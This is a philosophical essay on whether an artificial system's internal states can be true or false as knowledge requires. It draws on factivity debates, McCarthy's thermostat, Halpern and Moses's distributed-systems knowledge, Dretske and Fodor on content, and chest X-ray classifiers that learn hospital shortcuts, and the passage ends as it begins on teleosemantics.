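# Can the internal states of an artificial system be true or false in the way knowledge requires?

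## Why knowledge requires truth, and what that asks of a machine

Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is the case, such as that the shop is shut or that Vienna is the capital of Austria. Philosophers distinguish it from acquaintance with a person or a city, and from knowing how to ride a bicycle. People often ascribe it to machines, as when they say that a thermostat knows the room is cold or that a chatbot knows the date of a battle. Whether such remarks are literally true depends on what knowledge requires. Nearly all philosophers agree that knowledge is factive, meaning that nobody can know what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026) gives the example that 84 is not a prime number, so nobody has ever known that it is.

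The truth requirement is harder for a machine to meet than the many true things machines print and display might suggest. Only something that can be true or false can meet it, so a machine that knows something must have a state that represents the world as being a certain way, and it must be possible for states of that sort to misrepresent the world. Such a state is truth-apt, and its truth-condition is how the world must be for it to be true. A pebble is neither right nor wrong about the weather because nothing in it has a truth-condition.

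### Factivity, infallibility and certainty

Necessarily, if S knows that p, then p. In modal logic, with K for "S knows that" and □ for "necessarily", this is written □(Kp → p). The principle does not imply that S could not have been mistaken, just as the fact that the winner of a race must have finished it does not imply that the winner could not have tripped. Nor does it imply the much stronger Kp → □p, on which only necessary truths could be known. People easily confuse these claims, and the saying "if you know it, you can't be wrong" encourages the confusion. The saying is correct if it means that nobody both knows a thing and is wrong about it. So a machine need not be infallible to know things, any more than a person must be.

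Certainty is a separate matter, since it concerns how sure the subject is. Spectators may be certain that a home side far behind late in a match will lose, but if it then wins, they did not know that it would lose. Colin Radford argued that someone can also know a thing without believing it. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albert answers in a quiz on English history that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He thinks he is guessing, but he gets most of the other answers right too, because he once learned the dates and still remembers them. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some critics answer that Albert does believe it, tacitly, and others that he is too unsure to know it. None of them thinks that Albert's own view of whether he knows settles the question. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, makes the general point that people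 can fail to know something without being in a position to tell that they fail.

Truth does not depend on anyone establishing it. A tossed coin has landed heads or tails even if nobody checks. Likewise, whether a machine's internal state is true is a separate question from whether anyone can find out.

### Two pictures of knowing

On the more familiar view, to know that p is to believe that p, where p is true and some further conditions hold. The textbook version adds a single condition, that the believer has justification. Almost no epistemologist now thinks that truth, belief and justification are enough. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave an example in about 770 that shows why. Thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot and happen to find water under a rock. They had good grounds for their belief, but it was true only by luck. Edmund Gettier revived the problem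 in 1963, and no analysis proposed in the decades since has won wide agreement.

The repairs mostly concern the conditions other than truth and belief. The lightweight sense of "know" that some philosophers recognise also keeps truth and belief, but it drops justification. A teacher uses this sense when counting how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, without caring how they got the answer. A pupil who believes nothing about Vienna would still not count. Much everyday talk about what machines know may use "know" in this way.

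Williamson rejects the idea of building knowledge out of belief and other parts. He calls an attitude factive if, necessarily, one has it only to truths. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are both factive. He sets aside factive attitudes that are processes, such as forgetting, and calls the rest stative. He proposes that knowing is the most general factive stative attitude, the one a subject has to a proposition if the subject has any such attitude to it. He compares knowing to being coloured. Just as whatever is red or green is coloured, whoever sees or remembers that p knows that p. The comparison also explains why he does not expect to analyse knowledge into parts. Being coloured is necessary for being red, but nobody can name an independent condition that, added to being coloured, makes something red.

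He finds support in grammar. "I guessed incorrectly that he was guilty" makes sense, but "I knew incorrectly that he was guilty" is a contradiction. "I did not know that he was guilty, for he was innocent" also makes sense, so claiming to know something commits the speaker to its truth, but denying that one knows it does not.

On the belief-based account of knowledge, the state that can be true or false is the belief, which has the same content in either case. On Williamson's account, a machine that knows things must also be capable of error, even though a state of knowing is never false. His factive attitudes are attitudes to propositions, which are themselves true or false, and having such an attitude requires grasping the proposition. A man with no concept of chess can see Olga playing chess if she is in front of him, but he cannot see *that* she is playing chess. Williamson adds that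 grasping a proposition takes some minimal ability to deal rationally with it, so a device does not grasp one merely by changing in step with some fact. A subject who does grasp the proposition that Olga is playing chess can also take it to be true when she is only polishing the pieces.

The kind of state must allow for error, even if some instances of it could not be false. The belief that 84 is divisible by two cannot be false, because 84 is necessarily divisible by two. It still belongs to a kind that allows for error, because the person who holds it could have used the same sort of reasoning to reach the false belief that 91 is prime.

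### The case against factivity

Agreement about factivity is wide but not complete. In 2010 Allan Hazlett pointed out that people sometimes use "know" for things they take to be false, as when someone says after a run of surprises that everything he knew about a subject was wrong. Hazlett concluded that "know" is not a factive verb. Philosophers disagree about whether his argument also threatens the factivity of knowledge itself. Nagel (2011), in *Knowledge as a mental state*, reads him as doubting only the evidence from the verb, whereas Goh and Choo (2022), in *Addressing two recent challenges to the factive account of knowledge*, treat his argument as a challenge to factivity.

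The usual reply is that such remarks are not literal. The speaker takes the point of view of the person described, who thought at the time that they knew. Wesley Buckwalter tested this reply with five paraphrasing experiments in *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection* (2014). In one item from the supplementary materials, participants read that everyone knew stress caused ulcers, until two Australian doctors proved that bacteria were responsible. They then chose whether the opening words meant "Everyone thought they knew" or "Everyone really did know". Buckwalter concluded from the five experiments that people are not speaking literally when they say someone "knew" something false.

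In *Knowledge and Truth*, Buckwalter and Turri (2020) argue against factivity, the view that knowledge requires truth, by pointing out that many beliefs are only approximately true and so, strictly speaking, false. If knowledge requires truth, someone who believes the mailbox is two feet from the street does not know this when the distance is 1.95 feet, and the same goes for many everyday measurements. They propose that a representation can count as knowledge if it is close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand.

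*Knowledge, Adequacy, and Approximate Truth* reports an experiment in which 829 participants in the United States each read one short story. In one, an engineer called Drew needs the length of an existing foundation, either to the exact inch or to within ten inches, depending on the version. He uses a figure of either 9,905 or 9,910 inches; the real length is 9,910. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Drew knows the length of the foundation. Across all the stories, the mean rating for true answers was above 6. For false answers it was 3.35 when the task demanded exactness and 4.41 when the answer fell within the permitted margin. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so participants on average leaned slightly towards crediting someone with knowledge when their answer was false but within the margin.

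Perhaps these participants, too, were adopting Drew's point of view. To check, Buckwalter and Turri gave 405 new people the story about the cost of a ticket and made them choose between "knows" and "only thinks he knows". When Drew's answer was false but good enough, 62 per cent chose "knows". When it was false and the task required the exact price, 65 per cent chose "only thinks he knows". When it was true, about nine in ten chose "knows". Buckwalter and Turri conclude only that knowledge is typically true, roughly as birds typically fly.

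Goh and Choo accept that the reply about point of view does not cover these cases, but they ask which proposition the participants had in mind, since "Drew knows the length of the foundation" does not name one. They suspect that hardly anyone would agree that Drew knows the foundation to be exactly 9,905 inches long. He may well know that a figure of 9,905 inches will fit, or that the length is about 9,905 inches. Both are true in the story with the ten-inch margin and false in the story that demands exactness, which would explain the pattern in the ratings without any knowledge of falsehoods. This is a conjecture, because Goh and Choo offer no new data, but the experiment cannot rule it out. Buckwalter and Turri list as an open question whether people would credit Drew with knowing that the ticket costs a particular amount. Until someone tests that, the ratings are weak evidence against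 factivity.

*Justified True Belief revisited* (Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues, 2026), a newer preprint that has not been peer reviewed, does test definite propositions. In the study, 1,295 American adults judged whether a man called Steve knows, for instance, that an astrophysical phenomenon named Galactic Pulse exists. The stories varied his evidence, his confidence and whether the claim was true. Truth raised the share of "yes" answers by 18 percentage points, and confidence raised it by 42. When Steve was confident but wrong, the predicted share who still said that he knows was between 47 and 50 per cent, slightly below the "more than half" given in the abstract. That is a large share if it is impossible to know something false. However, participants could give only a yes or no and a graded rating. They had no option such as "only thinks he knows", so they could not mark a non-literal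 use of "knows". Buckwalter's explanation of the ulcer sentence could apply to many of their answers.

Even if knowledge does not require truth, a knower still needs states that have truth-conditions. In *Knowledge as a (Non-factive) Mental State*, Bricker (2023) considers three possible replacements for truth: closeness to the truth, adequacy for a purpose, and approval by an institution or community. He endorses none of them there, though he has defended non-factive accounts in other work. Any of the three would help a machine little. A figure can be close to the truth only if something would count as exactly right, which is why the pebble is not even approximately right about the weather. Similarly, a community cannot approve a claim if there is none.

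### Five questions about a state

It is easy to run several demands together when asking whether a machine has such a state. Four questions need separate answers.

1. Does the state have content, that is, does it represent anything as being so?
2. Is its truth-condition determinate enough for the state to be false?
3. Is the content observer-independent, or does the state have it only because someone interprets the machine in a certain way?
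4. Does the state have the belief role, the work in reasoning and action that makes it a case of holding something true?

A fifth question is whether the content is true, and answering it usually means looking at the world as well as the machine. A system could satisfy the conditions in the other four questions and still be mistaken, while a slip of paper from a fortune-telling machine can be true even though the machine satisfies hardly any of them.

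A representation's content is distinct from its vehicle. The vehicle is the physical thing that carries the content, such as ink on a page, a pattern of firing in a brain, or a row of voltages in a chip. The content is what the vehicle represents. "It is raining" and "il pleut" are different vehicles with the same content. A vehicle can also lack the properties of what it represents, as when a flat map represents a mountain. An engineer can describe every voltage in a chip without establishing what the voltages represent, or whether they represent anything.

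A state may have some content but not enough to be false. When burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, the signal is false if it means that there is a fire, but true if it means that there are particles in the air, in which case the alarm has worked correctly. We can ask the manufacturer which meaning was intended. If there is nobody to ask about a state, and nothing else decides between the possible readings, there is no fact about whether it represents things correctly or incorrectly.

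The alarm's signal means fire because people decided that it should. Content that a thing has because other minds gave it a meaning is called derived content, and the standard example is the meaning of ink on paper. Original content is content that is not derived, and human beliefs are the usual example. My neighbour's belief that it is raining does not seem to depend on anyone interpreting it. The distinction is about what gives a state its content, not what caused the state. If a parent teaches a child that whales are mammals, the belief is still the child's own. So the fact that people built and trained a machine does not show that all its content is derived.

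Writers who want observer-independent content often ask for "intrinsic" content, which can mean either content that does not depend on interpreters or content fixed by what is inside the system, whatever its history and surroundings. Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth illustrates the difference. A traveller unknowingly arrives on a planet where the stuff in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. As Bricker summarises the case, after enough time there the traveller's new beliefs about "water" concern XYZ and no longer H₂O, and no change inside the traveller need account for the difference. If that is right, the contents of ordinary human beliefs depend on surroundings, though not on an onlooker who assigns them. It would then be unreasonable to require a machine to have content fixed entirely from within, since people do not have it either.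 To be observer-independent, content only has to be independent of interpreters.

The belief role separates taking something to be true from imagining it or keeping a record of it. A person who pictures a dragon in the garden has a state with content, which may be false, but does not stay indoors because of it. Williamson notes that the difference between believing something and merely fancying it lies partly in dispositions to reason and act. He gives the example of a man in a religious sect who sincerely reports believing that the world will end next year but is unwilling to cash in his pension. His unwillingness suggests that he does not really believe it. For a machine, the corresponding evidence is how a state affects the rest of the processing and the output. A disk containing the text of an encyclopaedia holds many true sentences, but none of them has the belief role as long as they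 are only stored.

### Neural networks, probes and interventions

You can see how a thermostat works by opening its case, but inspecting a neural network, the kind of program behind present-day chatbots and image classifiers, reveals mostly numbers. A network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs on a large collection of examples are close to the desired ones. Nobody writes down rules for the task, so there are no programmer's notes on what a given unit is for.

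A network's activations are the numbers its units produce for a particular input. They change with every input, whereas the weights are fixed after training. The activations of one layer form a vector, h, which is a list that can have thousands of entries in a large network. These patterns of activation are the natural candidates for vehicles.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from h. Suppose the network writes captions for photographs. Researchers sort a collection of photographs into day and night, record h for each, and fit a formula such as σ(w·h + b), where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts the result into a probability. If the probe does well on new photographs, the activations carry information about whether it was night. This shows that an outsider can extract the information, but the rest of the network may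 not use it. The researchers also chose the label, and if every night photograph in the collection is dark, a probe for night and a probe for darkness will give the same answers.

Interventions test whether the network uses a state. The researcher changes h, for example by adding a multiple of w to it, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the new output with the old. If a push in the "night" direction adds street lamps and stars to the caption of a sunlit square, then the later processing depends on that aspect of h. A probe alone cannot show this dependence, which bears on whether the state plays the role of a belief. Even a successful intervention may not settle whether the direction stood for night or for darkness. Photographs of dark rooms at noon would help to separate those two, but they would not separate night from lit street lamps, and at some point choosing between candidate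 contents requires an argument about what gives a state its truth-condition.

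## A thermostat and a network of processors: knowledge by definition

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held that a thermostat has beliefs. His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about other subjects, such as who won the battle of Waterloo, or about its own beliefs. He admits that nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat and that he defends it partly as a provocation. But he thinks the ascription is legitimate, and that such a simple case shows clearly what ascribing a belief involves.

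McCarthy ascribes beliefs to a machine using a rule, B(s, p), under which a machine in state s believes the sentence p. Whoever writes the rule also picks the language, and nothing in the machine has to correspond to the words. McCarthy writes that the internal structure of "The room is too cold" is "a part of our language ...". A rule is better if the beliefs it ascribes arise from observation or from other beliefs, are mostly consistent, and lead to actions that serve the machine's goals. It should also ascribe no more beliefs than the behaviour requires, which rules out ascribing beliefs to stones.

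On McCarthy's account, a thermostat can have a false belief. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, he wondered whether the thermostat there mistakenly believed that it was too cold, though the cause turned out to be a stuck valve. He later gave the example of telling a child that a candle held under a thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot. But the candle does heat the air around the sensor, so the belief is false if it is about the room and true if it is about that air. The smoke alarm and the burnt toast present the same difficulty. McCarthy's criteria do not favour either reading, since a thermostat with beliefs and goals about the air at its sensor would behave identically. He doubts that equally good ascriptions will often differ radically, and compares the task to deciphering a coded message, where two different solutions almost never fit unless the message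 is very short. But a thermostat has only three states, which makes it like a very short message, so both readings can fit.

The philosopher John Searle found it absurd to credit a thermostat, which he calls a "hunk of metal on the wall", with beliefs. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, best known for arguing that running a program is not enough for understanding, Searle (1980) asserts, expressly without argument, that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. That will not persuade anyone who doubts the starting point. He also asks what it would take for a thermostat's beliefs to be nervous, dogmatic or superstitious, but a state can be true or false without being capable of any of these. His better objection is that whether something has a mind cannot depend on the observer. If it did, people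 could choose to treat hurricanes as having minds and each other as having none.

McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never credited telephones and light switches with beliefs. He thinks it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way for someone to express what they know about it. He compares thermostats to 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need numbers if all sets were that small. This answers the worry that beliefs would turn up everywhere, but the thermostat's beliefs still seem to be observer-relative, because the best way for someone to express what they know about a machine depends partly on that person. McCarthy would even say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after its wires to the furnace have been cut, because saying so could help whoever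 repairs it.

### Knowledge as correlation

Some computer scientists in the 1980s gave "knows" a meaning that does not require anyone to assign sentences to a machine's states. They did so because engineers who design networks use the word. An engineer might say that a sender, once it receives an acknowledgement, knows that the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, observe that formal proofs about networks had traditionally avoided this way of talking, and they set out to make it exact.

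A run is a complete history of the network from time 0 onwards, and a point (r, t) is a run r at a time t. Halpern and Moses identify a system with the set R of all its possible runs. At each point, each processor i has a view, v(i, r, t), which could be the processor's current internal state or the whole history of what it has sent and received. They then define knowledge as follows.

K_i p holds at (r, t) if and only if p holds at every point (r′, t′) of R at which v(i, r′, t′) = v(i, r, t).

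A processor knows whatever is true at every possible point that it cannot distinguish from the current one. Once the sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived, because in every possible run an acknowledgement comes only after delivery.

The proof that this kind of knowledge is factive takes two lines.

1. Suppose K_i p holds at (r, t). Then p holds at every point where i has the view that it has at (r, t).
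2. One of those points is (r, t) itself, so p holds at (r, t).

Nothing in the proof concerns how well the processor works or whether it understands anything.

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed much the same idea for robots, under the name of situated automata. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts it with the prevailing view that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) defines knowledge by the correlation between a machine's state and the state of its environment, so a machine can know things, in this sense, without storing any sentences. The paper applies the definition to circuits, beginning with single logic gates.

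The definition also gives machines a lot of knowledge that nobody would expect them to have. Every processor knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. If it knows p, it knows that it knows p, and if it does not know p, it knows that it does not. Williamson pointed out that people can fail to know something without knowing that they don't know it. Halpern and Moses stress that a processor need not be aware of its knowledge or compute it. Even a processor with the same view at every point knows whatever is true throughout the system. A pebble has only one view, so if the designer includes only runs in which it is always raining, the pebble knows that it is raining.

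Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call this notion of knowledge external. The designer uses it to reason about the system, but a process cannot use it to answer questions. Difficulties arise only if someone takes the theorem as evidence that the processor has states that can be true or false in the way a belief can.

### A sensor that is half a degree out

Consider a thermostat whose sensor is accurate to within half a degree and which switches on whenever the reading is below 19. Let its view be either "on" or "off". When it is on, the reading is below 19, so the true temperature is below 19.5. This holds at every point where the thermostat is on, so when it is on it knows that the room is below 19.5 degrees. It does not know that the room is below 19, even when the room is at 12, because in some possible run it is on when the temperature is 19.3 and the reading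 is 18.9.

Suppose R also includes a run in which the contact sticks in the "on" position and the room warms to 25 degrees. The thermostat is then on at some point when the room is not below 19.5, so it never knows that the room is below 19.5, even in runs where the contact works perfectly. When it is on, it still knows that either the room is below 19.5 or the contact is stuck, but that doesn't establish whether the room is cold.

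A well-known puzzle about two generals depends on the same feature. They are camped on separate hills and will win only if they attack together, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They communicate by a messenger, who might be captured. General A proposes an attack at dawn, but cannot rely on B until an acknowledgement arrives. B cannot rely on A until B knows that the acknowledgement got through, so A must acknowledge that as well, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals never attack, even if the messenger gets through every time, because he might have been captured. An attack would require common knowledge, meaning that both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without limit, and messages cannot produce common knowledge if any of them might be lost. This is a sensible result for generals and network designers, because a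 plan that works only if every message arrives is unsafe.

The designer chooses what the thermostat's local state contains, as well as the set of runs. If that state includes the reading itself, and the reading is 18.2, then the temperature is at most 18.7 and the thermostat does know that the room is below 19. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) gives a rule of thumb that a component's local state should contain the information it may use in deciding what to do. The sensor's circuit uses the number, but the relay behind it responds only to "on" or "off", so whether the thermostat knows that the room is below 19 depends on which of them the designer treats as the knower.

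The choice of propositions matters as well. In an example that Fagin and colleagues discuss, two robots called Alice and Bob observe their surroundings, never forget anything and then exchange honest messages. Alice cannot be unsure whether it is raining and also know that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is dry and Bob does not know that it is dry. If it were dry, Bob could tell Alice that he does not know that it is raining, and she would work out that it is dry. But neither of them knew whether it was raining, and they cannot find out just by talking to each other. So it must be raining. The same reasoning applies wherever Alice has the same information, so she knows that it is raining, which contradicts the assumption that she is unsure.

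Alice can be in that position after all if the statement is "the line between us is working" instead of "it is raining". She sends "Hello" and Bob receives it. Bob now knows that the line is working, but Alice does not know whether her message arrived. If the line had been down, Bob could not have told whether it had failed or Alice had not written. The earlier argument fails here because Bob cannot send his message over a line that is down.

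Once the designer has chosen the runs, the views and the propositions, whether a component knows something is a matter of fact. The correlation between a thermostat and a room does not depend on anyone's interpretation, and in this respect the definition holds up better against Searle's objection than McCarthy's ascriptions do. But the definition still needs a designer, because a thermostat has useful knowledge only if someone leaves some possible runs out of R. If R contained every physically possible run, it would include runs in which contacts stick, wires melt or someone holds a candle under the sensor, so the thermostat would know almost nothing about the temperature of the room.

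Suppose the designer leaves the stuck contact out of the model and one winter the contact sticks anyway, so that the thermostat is on when the room is at 25 degrees. The designer's model of the thermostat is then wrong. The definition applies only to points in R, and this is not one of them, so we cannot use it to say that the thermostat is wrong about the room, though it would be natural to say so.

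### Must information be true?

Fred Dretske's 1981 theory of information has a similar structure. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) summarise it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a state s carries the information that p if and only if P(p | s) = 1, provided that certain background conditions hold. Dretske also required that p not already be certain, so the pebble carries no information about facts that hold at every point. The background conditions play the same role as the choice of R in Halpern and Moses. If the contact is sound, the thermostat's being on carries the information that the room is below 19.5 degrees. If the thermostat has any chance of being on in a warm room, the probability drops below 1 and the state does not carry that information.

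On both accounts, what we can infer from a state depends on all the circumstances in which it can occur, and this is why the state cannot be false. Let [s] be the set of possible points at which a component is in state s. The most that the component can know in s is that the actual point is in [s], and everything else it knows follows from that. Whenever the component is in s, the actual point is in [s] by definition. Adding the warm room with the stuck contact enlarges [on], so we can infer less from the "on" state, but the state is still not false.

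Other theorists, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, require only that the state make p more probable. Suppose the room is below 19.5 degrees for 450 hours out of 1,000, and the thermostat is on for 400 hours. The room is below 19.5 for 398 of those 400 hours, and in the other two the contact is stuck and the room is warm. Then P(below 19.5) is 0.45 and P(below 19.5 | on) is 398/400, or 0.995. The on state does not carry the information that the room is below 19.5 by Dretske's standard, but by the weaker standard it carries information to that effect whenever the thermostat is on, including the two hours when the room is warm.

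Philosophers disagree about whether false information counts as information. Luciano Floridi holds that information must be true, and that false information is no more information than a false policeman is a policeman. Part of the view's appeal is that it would explain why knowledge, which he builds on information, must also be true. Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini replied in 2010 that the main notions of information in computer science and cognitive science do not require truth. On their view, a signal can carry information about a fire by raising the probability that there is one, even if nothing is burning, and a sentence can carry the information that the earth has two moons, although the earth has only one.

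Scarantino and Piccinini seem to be right about how scientists use the word "information". However, their sentence about the moons is false because it already has a meaning, whereas their signal that raises the probability of a fire is not false when there is no fire, any more than dark clouds are false when it stays dry. The thermostat's "on" state is like the signal. It raises the probability that the room is below 19, that it is night and that it is January, and the probabilities don't determine which of these it represents. Under the weaker definition, a state can carry the information that p when p is false, but that is not enough for misrepresentation. Dretske distinguished representing something from carrying information about it. He tied what a state represents to the information it carried at the end of a learning period, and later to its function.

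Halpern and Moses do allow processors to be wrong. Their "epistemic interpretation" assigns each processor, at each point, a set of sentences that it "believes", which depends only on the processor's history. These sentences may be false. If no processor believes a false sentence at any point in R, the interpretation counts as a knowledge interpretation. As in McCarthy's account, someone has to write the rule that pairs states with sentences.

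The thermostat example suggests that a machine's "knowledge" may be factive because someone has defined it in a way that rules out error, which should be tested on more complicated machines. The designer chose which propositions to consider and which runs to count as possible, and the proof of factivity would hold for any choice. To be right about a room in the way that a person can be, a machine needs a state that still represents the room as cold when the contact sticks and the room is warm, and something other than a designer's list has to give the state that meaning.

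## An X-ray classifier that responds to the hospital instead of the disease

If the states of a neural network have content, training is the obvious source of it. Networks that classify chest X-rays are a good test case because researchers have learned a lot about what these networks respond to, which is often something other than the disease.

### What the networks learned

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images were labelled "pneumonia", compared with about 1 per cent at each of the other two sources. The researchers trained networks to predict the label and measured their performance by AUC, the probability that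 a network scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals mixed together. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not used in training. It did best on the mixture because it could improve its ranking there by telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the same mixture. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right helped identify the hospital, but most regions of the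 image were enough on their own.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same total number of pneumonia cases in each sample. When the rate was 5 per cent at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but was 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there were positive, but performance there clearly did not improve as it did at the first two hospitals. Zech and colleagues also suggested that a network might learn to give higher scores to images from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, but they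 did not show that theirs did so.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a COVID-19 detector the way other groups had, with positive images from one collection and negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the collections therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. The network lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. In one pair of images, one positive and one negative, the researchers also swapped the left-right markers. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size hardly ever had as large an effect. Maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, so the network may also have used real signs of the disease.

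Researchers call a feature like the marker a shortcut because it predicts the label without being a sign of the disease. Current medical models still use shortcuts. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to X-rays that showed none. This also changed the predictions of every diagnostic model they tested for the other diseases. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for hernia. Some of these changes may have been correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart when the researchers asked for something else.

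A chest drain is a tube that treats a collapsed lung, so it often appears in X-rays of patients with that condition. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and reports, and found that its AUC was only slightly higher for patients with drains (0.840) than for those without (0.812). They also found that the drain labels were wrong in three of the five images they inspected, so we can conclude little from the size of that gap.

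Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, obtained a much larger effect by training a network on images in which drains and collapsed lungs mostly went together. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images where the two still mostly went together and 0.23 on those where they mostly did not. An AUC below 0.5 here means that the network mostly ranked healthy patients with drains above sick patients without them. Kina and Petersen then rescaled the scores separately for patients with and without drains, which raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 without changing the network. This can work only if the network already tended to give sick patients higher scores than healthy patients with the same drain status, so its output depended on both the drain and the disease.

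### Three readings of a thousand images

Suppose a network for detecting pneumonia has a state P, a pattern of activation that produces the output "positive". P might mean that the patient has pneumonia, that the image would have been labelled "pneumonia" if it had been in the training set, or that the image comes from a portable scanner. The first two meanings differ because software at Mount Sinai labelled an image positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, and because doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from symptoms that X-rays don't show.

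In an invented test on 1,000 new images, 300 come from portable scanners and 200 show patients with pneumonia. The network goes into P on 300 images, of which 288 come from portable scanners, 180 show patients with pneumonia, and 210 would get the label.

| What P says | Times true | Times false |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has pneumonia | 180 | 120 |
| The image would get the label "pneumonia" | 210 | 90 |
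| The image comes from a portable scanner | 288 | 12 |
| The patient has pneumonia or the image comes from a portable scanner | 297 | 3 |
| The image has some feature that puts the network into P | 300 | 0 |

The network does the same thing in every row, yet P is true anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the reading. Choosing the reading that makes P true most often would not help, because that is always the last one, which makes error impossible. The thermostat's "on" state had the same problem.

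Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a state that dogs normally cause but that a horse sometimes causes in bad light. If a state represents whatever causes it, then this one represents "a dog or a horse in bad light", so it is true of the horse, even though we want to count it as false. The dog also affects the state only through reflected light and an image on the retina, and either of these could be what the state represents.

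The standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark things moving past it. In a pond nearly all of them are flies, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet flicked across its view. Its visual state might mean that there is a fly, a small dark moving thing, or a fly or a pellet. The pellet makes the state false only if the state means that there is a fly.

### Which cause depends on which

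Fodor's own solution compares the state's causes. Horses in bad light cause the dog state only because they look like dogs, and dogs cause it. If dogs stopped causing the state, such horses would stop too, but if the horses stopped, dogs would still cause it. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. Roughly, a state S means X if Xs cause S, and anything else that causes S does so only because Xs do, but not the other way around.

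1. Xs cause S.
2. Anything else that causes S does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.

These are facts about what would happen under various conditions, so they do not depend on anyone interpreting the system.

Now suppose a network relies entirely on marks of the portable scanner. Pneumonia causes P only because hospitals tend to use portable scanners on patients who have it. If portable scans stopped causing P, pneumonia would stop causing it too. But if the hospital sent all its pneumonia patients to the fixed scanners, portable scans would still cause P. On Fodor's account, then, P means that the image comes from a portable scanner. It is true even when the patient on the portable scanner is healthy, and it is false 12 times in 300.

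Fodor meant dependence among a system's present dispositions, not in how it acquired them. So even if the network would never have picked up on scanners had they not gone together with pneumonia in the training set, that does not make the scanner's effect depend on the disease in Fodor's sense.

The network that Kina and Petersen studied is harder for Fodor, because the drain and the disease both affected its score, and neither effect seems to depend on the other. A result on microscope slides also suggests this kind of independence. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports that Zhang altered the features of a pathology model so that a classifier could hardly recover the hospital from them. The AUC for the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. If two causes of a state are independent in this way, neither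 meets the second condition, and Fodor's account gives the state neither content.

It can also make a state represent something too close to the receiver. Flies set off the frog's state only because they are small, dark and moving, so the state means that a small, dark, moving thing is present, and the frog makes no mistake when a pellet sets it off. By the same reasoning, a portable scanner causes P only through the marks it leaves, so P means that the marks are present. For people, Fodor answers that we recognise dogs by an open-ended range of signs, none of which is essential, but that answer doesn't help with a network that relies on a metal token.

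### Content from function

Several other philosophers derive content from function, an approach called teleosemantics. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. A failing heart still has that function. If a state likewise has the function of indicating something, it can misrepresent by failing to do so, and this doesn't require an interpreter.

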